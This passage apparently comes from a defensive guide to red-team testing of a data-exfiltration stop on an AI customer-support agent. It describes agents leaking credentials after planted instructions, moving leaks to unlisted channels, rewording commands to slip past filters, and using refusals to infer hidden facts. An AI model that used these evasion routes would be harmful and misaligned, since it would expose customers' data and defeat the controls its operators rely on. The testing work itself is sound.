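For each outbound channel, the team also needs a receiver it controls, such as a mailbox, a website, a server that answers name lookups, or an outsider's account on any shared page. Niu and colleagues simulated 16 Google Workspace services, recorded every call, and searched nine kinds of output for planted credentials. A simulated tool shows what the agent tried to send, but not whether the network proxy would have blocked it. The support agent's test should therefore send real traffic inside a closed network.

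Searching for exact markers undercounts leaks, because an agent can encode, split or paraphrase data. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests leak detectors on all three methods, and on slow leaks over 20-turn conversations. A stop condition is easier to judge than a detector, because any message that reaches a forbidden recipient after the trigger is a failure, whatever it contains. The team needs the markers only to measure how much leaked.

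### Paired tasks and five measures

Each leaking task should be paired with a legitimate task that uses the same tools. In one pair, the agent reads a customer's record, then replies to that customer in the legitimate task or sends the record to someone else in the leaking one. Shah and Kathrotia's benchmark, published in November 2026, scores multi-step attacks and legitimate work together. Its 360 harmful tasks, which include leaks, use the same 32 tools as half of its 200 legitimate tasks. For example, one tool posts test results to Slack in a legitimate task and leaks database credentials in a harmful one. A defence that banned the tool would stop the leak but fail the legitimate task.

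The team should first test the enforcement point without a language model, by sending it fixed sequences of tool calls. The team can then run the live agent on tickets that contain planted instructions, both with the stop off and with it on. If the agent leaks no data with the stop off, the absence of leaks with it on is not evidence that the stop works.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Completed leaks | Leaking runs in which a forbidden recipient got a message after the trigger |
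| Amount leaked | Customers or credentials whose data arrived, including anything that left before the stop took effect |
| False stops | Legitimate runs in which the stop blocked an outbound action |
| Finished tasks | Legitimate runs with the right result, with the stop off and on |
| Delay | Time that the check adds to each call, and time from ticket to reply, including any wait for a supervisor |

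### Attempts and completed leaks

A team needs both the gateway's log, which counts attempted calls, and the receivers, which count completed leaks. Shah and Kathrotia's results show why. Their defence, CompGuard, tracks where data came from and uses the operating system to confine each tool. It caught the attempt in all 35 credential-theft tasks, which they report as a 100% block rate. But in one task, 18 bytes of marked data, enough for many passwords, reached the test receiver before CompGuard killed the program. The program had permission to use that connection, and the check didn't finish until after the data had gone. A log of blocked attempts would have shown all 35 as blocked and missed this leak.

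If there are many blocked attempts and no leaks, the stop is working but something keeps prompting the agent to send data. The team should look for the cause in the tickets and the model.

An agent can also leak more often but leak less in total. Niu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the agent platform OpenClaw and on SeClaw, a variant with added defences. In tasks about credentials crossing a boundary, the attack success rate was 8.2% on OpenClaw and 17.1% on SeClaw. But SeClaw had the better security score, which gives more weight to the most damaging credentials. It scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for OpenClaw. Some tasks count it as a leak when the agent shows a credential to the user who asked to see the settings, so these rates include more than leaks to outsiders.

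CompGuard wrongly blocked 2 of 100 legitimate developer tasks. The agent finished 98 of them, compared with 91 without CompGuard, mainly because it no longer ran out of turns. The checks added about 61 microseconds per call, which would matter far less for the support agent than the wait for a supervisor.

### Breaking each assumption on purpose

The rule assumes that the labels are right, the list of outbound actions is complete, and the session record follows the data. The team should test what happens when each assumption fails:

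| Test | What failure looks like in the logs | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong label:** the agent reads marked records from a folder wrongly labelled Public, then sends an email | The session's level stays at Public and the email goes out | The label, and the copying process that lost it |
| **Unlisted channel:** the agent tries every tool, command and link preview that might reach a receiver | A receiver records an arrival that matches no outbound call in the gateway's log | The tool's classification if the gateway logged the call as internal; the network proxy if it logged no call |
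| **Simultaneous calls:** the agent requests a sensitive read and a send in one step | The gateway approves the send using the session record from before the read | The order in which the enforcement point handles calls |
| **Subagent:** a subagent reads marked data and reports to a parent that can send email | The parent's session record doesn't change when the report arrives | The code that combines the two records |
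| **Saved memory:** the agent saves a note about marked data, and a later session loads it | The note has no label, or the later session's record ignores it | The memory store if the label is missing; the loading code if the record ignores it |
| **Second session:** the agent reads some records, then starts again on the same ticket | The daily total restarts, or old data is in the new context while the session record is empty | The shared counter or the reset |
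| **Repeated attempts:** after a refusal, the agent rewords the message or switches tools | A send to the forbidden recipient succeeds without a release | The session record if the same tool succeeds; the list of outbound actions if another tool does |

A timing fault may appear only once in hundreds of runs, so the test of simultaneous calls needs many repeats with different delays. There is little published evidence to guide this test. The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only two papers on agents that check something and then act after it has changed. *Ring-0 by Default* reports that parallel calls and subagents in the coding agents it examined write to shared files without locks. In Codex CLI, one of these agents, nothing distinguishes a forged sender line in a subagent's report from a real one. The subagent test should therefore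 include a false sender, and the enforcement software should take the sender and the label from its own records.

Closing one channel can move a leak to another, so the team should retest every channel after each repair. SeClaw replaced free-text notifications with a tool that has a message field. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been redacting credentials in free text, but Niu and colleagues found that it then put them in the message field. The platforms also masked credentials on screen but wrote them in full to a log file. When a user later asked about recent tool calls, the agent could read the log and repeat the credentials. The team should search its logs for markers and label those logs as sensitive.

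Testers should let the agent continue after a refusal, which was impossible in Rahman and Kim's single-action trials. Shah and Kathrotia tried a filter that searched command text for dangerous patterns. In one class of attack, the agent succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter and 17 of the same 30 without it. They attribute the increase to the agent rewriting commands after it saw the filter's error messages. Two extra successes are too few to show that the filter did harm, but it didn't help.

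### A guardrail on the tools

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested a guardrail that enforced its own rule but hardly changed the outcome. They studied agents whose memory held both a policy that the company had revoked and its replacement. A software filter could remove revoked records before the agent read them. Agents on two memory systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials without the filter and never took it with the filter.

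Shen and colleagues then gave the agents decoy tools for reading files, running commands, sending data and using an approved service, along with a fake secret. Nine models went through four scenarios ten times each, which made 360 runs for each control:

| Control | Used a dangerous tool | Read the secret | Secret reached a report or outbound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 18 | 9 |
| Remove records marked as revoked before the agent reads them | 8 | 1 | 0 |
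| Also remove older records that contradict newer ones | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse dangerous shell commands | 62 | 18 | 7 |

The command guardrail refused a command in nine runs, and the agents didn't bypass any of those refusals. The guardrail still failed because the revoked policy led agents to take actions that the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous. The two controls that acted before the agent read its memory reduced every count.

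Shen and colleagues conclude that the reliable place to stop an agent is when it reads the sensitive data. That conclusion is too broad because they tested only one tool guardrail, which classified commands and didn't remember what data the agent had accessed. A session-level stop, which tracks that access, would also have allowed dangerous commands that send nothing out. But reading the secret would have triggered it in those 18 runs, and it could then have blocked the later sends if the company had labelled the secret and listed the channel. The study didn't test this.

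The three counts are still a useful model for a company's own test. A run tests the stop only if the agent reads the secret, and the stop has failed if the secret then reaches an outside destination.

### Failures across sessions

Many benchmarks can't detect leaks between sessions because they clear the agent's context after each task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees administrator credentials while debugging and reuses them in another session four days later. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives one closer to the support agent, in which an agent looks up one customer's balance and later mentions it to another.

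Shen and colleagues show how a protective mark can disappear when an agent writes to memory. They took decisions that agents had based on the revoked policy and saved them as ordinary records. Later agents took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs even with the filter on, because the saved decisions had no revocation mark. When the decisions went through the memory system's usual process, which stored only 12% of them, the rate was 8% to 13%. Customer data could lose its protection in the same way if the software labels a record but not the agent's note about it.

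The saved-memory test should therefore check separately whether the agent saved the data, whether the next session loaded it, and whether the data got out. *MemSecBench* (2026) runs similar checks for harmful instructions in 310 linked cases, and checks the outside effects in the service's own records. It also tests whether a repair removes the harmful memory and keeps the useful content. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests whether instructions from outside content survive in memory and affect a new session, and separately measures whether the agent completes legitimate tasks. A company could adapt both methods by planting marked customer data instead of instructions.

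*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) has 288 invented cases in which an agent can work out a sensitive fact only by combining records from several sessions. If the agent doesn't reveal the fact, the benchmark checks whether it received all the necessary records, because an agent that didn't receive them hasn't shown that it can keep the secret. As with the support agent's joined customer and complaint tables, the data's owner has to label the combination as sensitive.

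Like SPA, *MemLineage* (2026) stores a label with each saved item. It points out that an attacker who can write to the store could change a label that has no cryptographic protection.

Session-wide labels cause false stops in memory too, so *AgentKernel* (2026) labels individual items instead, despite the risk that an attacker can hide where an item came from and so make its label too permissive. The support agent needs few notes between tickets, so false stops from session-wide labels would do it little harm.

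### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can reveal information. Suppose the agent requests a named person's record, and the gateway returns "access denied" for customers and "not found" for everyone else. The agent learns whether that person is a customer without reading a record, so the trigger doesn't fire and the agent can email what it learned. Chinaei calls this causality laundering.

Chinaei's remedy records each refused call, treats the next call as possibly influenced by it, and blocks that call. In the evaluation, this system blocked three hand-built attacks, one of which used a refusal. A simpler version that tracked only where values had appeared before missed all three. The evaluation didn't include a language model, and Chinaei doesn't report how often the system blocks legitimate calls. It could do so often, because an agent that is refused one file may have a good reason to open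 another. Chinaei also acknowledges that the system can miss an attack that spreads over several later calls. The published steps, if followed literally, would block every call after the first refusal, because each blocked call would count as a new refusal.

The support agent's company could instead return the same answer for "denied" and "not found", and treat a refused request for a credential as if the agent had read the credential. To test this, the team can request records for marked customers and for nonexistent ones, then compare the answers and response times.

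### Zero leaks in 100 runs

Suppose the team runs 100 independent leaking tasks with the stop on and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Given this result, the true leak rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent runs without a leak.

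Repeating a task doesn't necessarily provide independent evidence. Shen and colleagues found that most combinations of scenario and model gave the same result in all ten trials. If the team's 100 runs were ten tasks repeated ten times, and every repeat gave the same result, the team would have only ten independent observations, and the limit would be about 26%. New tasks therefore provide more evidence than repeats, except in timing tests.

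Published error rates of zero need the same caution. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports no successful attacks and no false alarms in the scenarios it evaluated. One scenario was a simulated data theft in which the agent tried for 12 rounds, but these were all part of one attempt, so they aren't 12 independent tests.

The 3% limit also assumes that future attempts resemble the test runs. That may be reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker chooses methods deliberately. If the team missed one outbound channel, 100 random tasks might never use it, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Even without adapting, if each ticket had a 3% chance of causing a leak, an attacker who filed 100 tickets would have about a 95% chance of causing at least one.

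The team should also give skilled testers the rules, labels and tool list, and let them change their approach after each refusal. It can add every route they find around the stop to the fixed tests, and rerun those tests whenever someone adds a tool, changes a label or updates the agent software.
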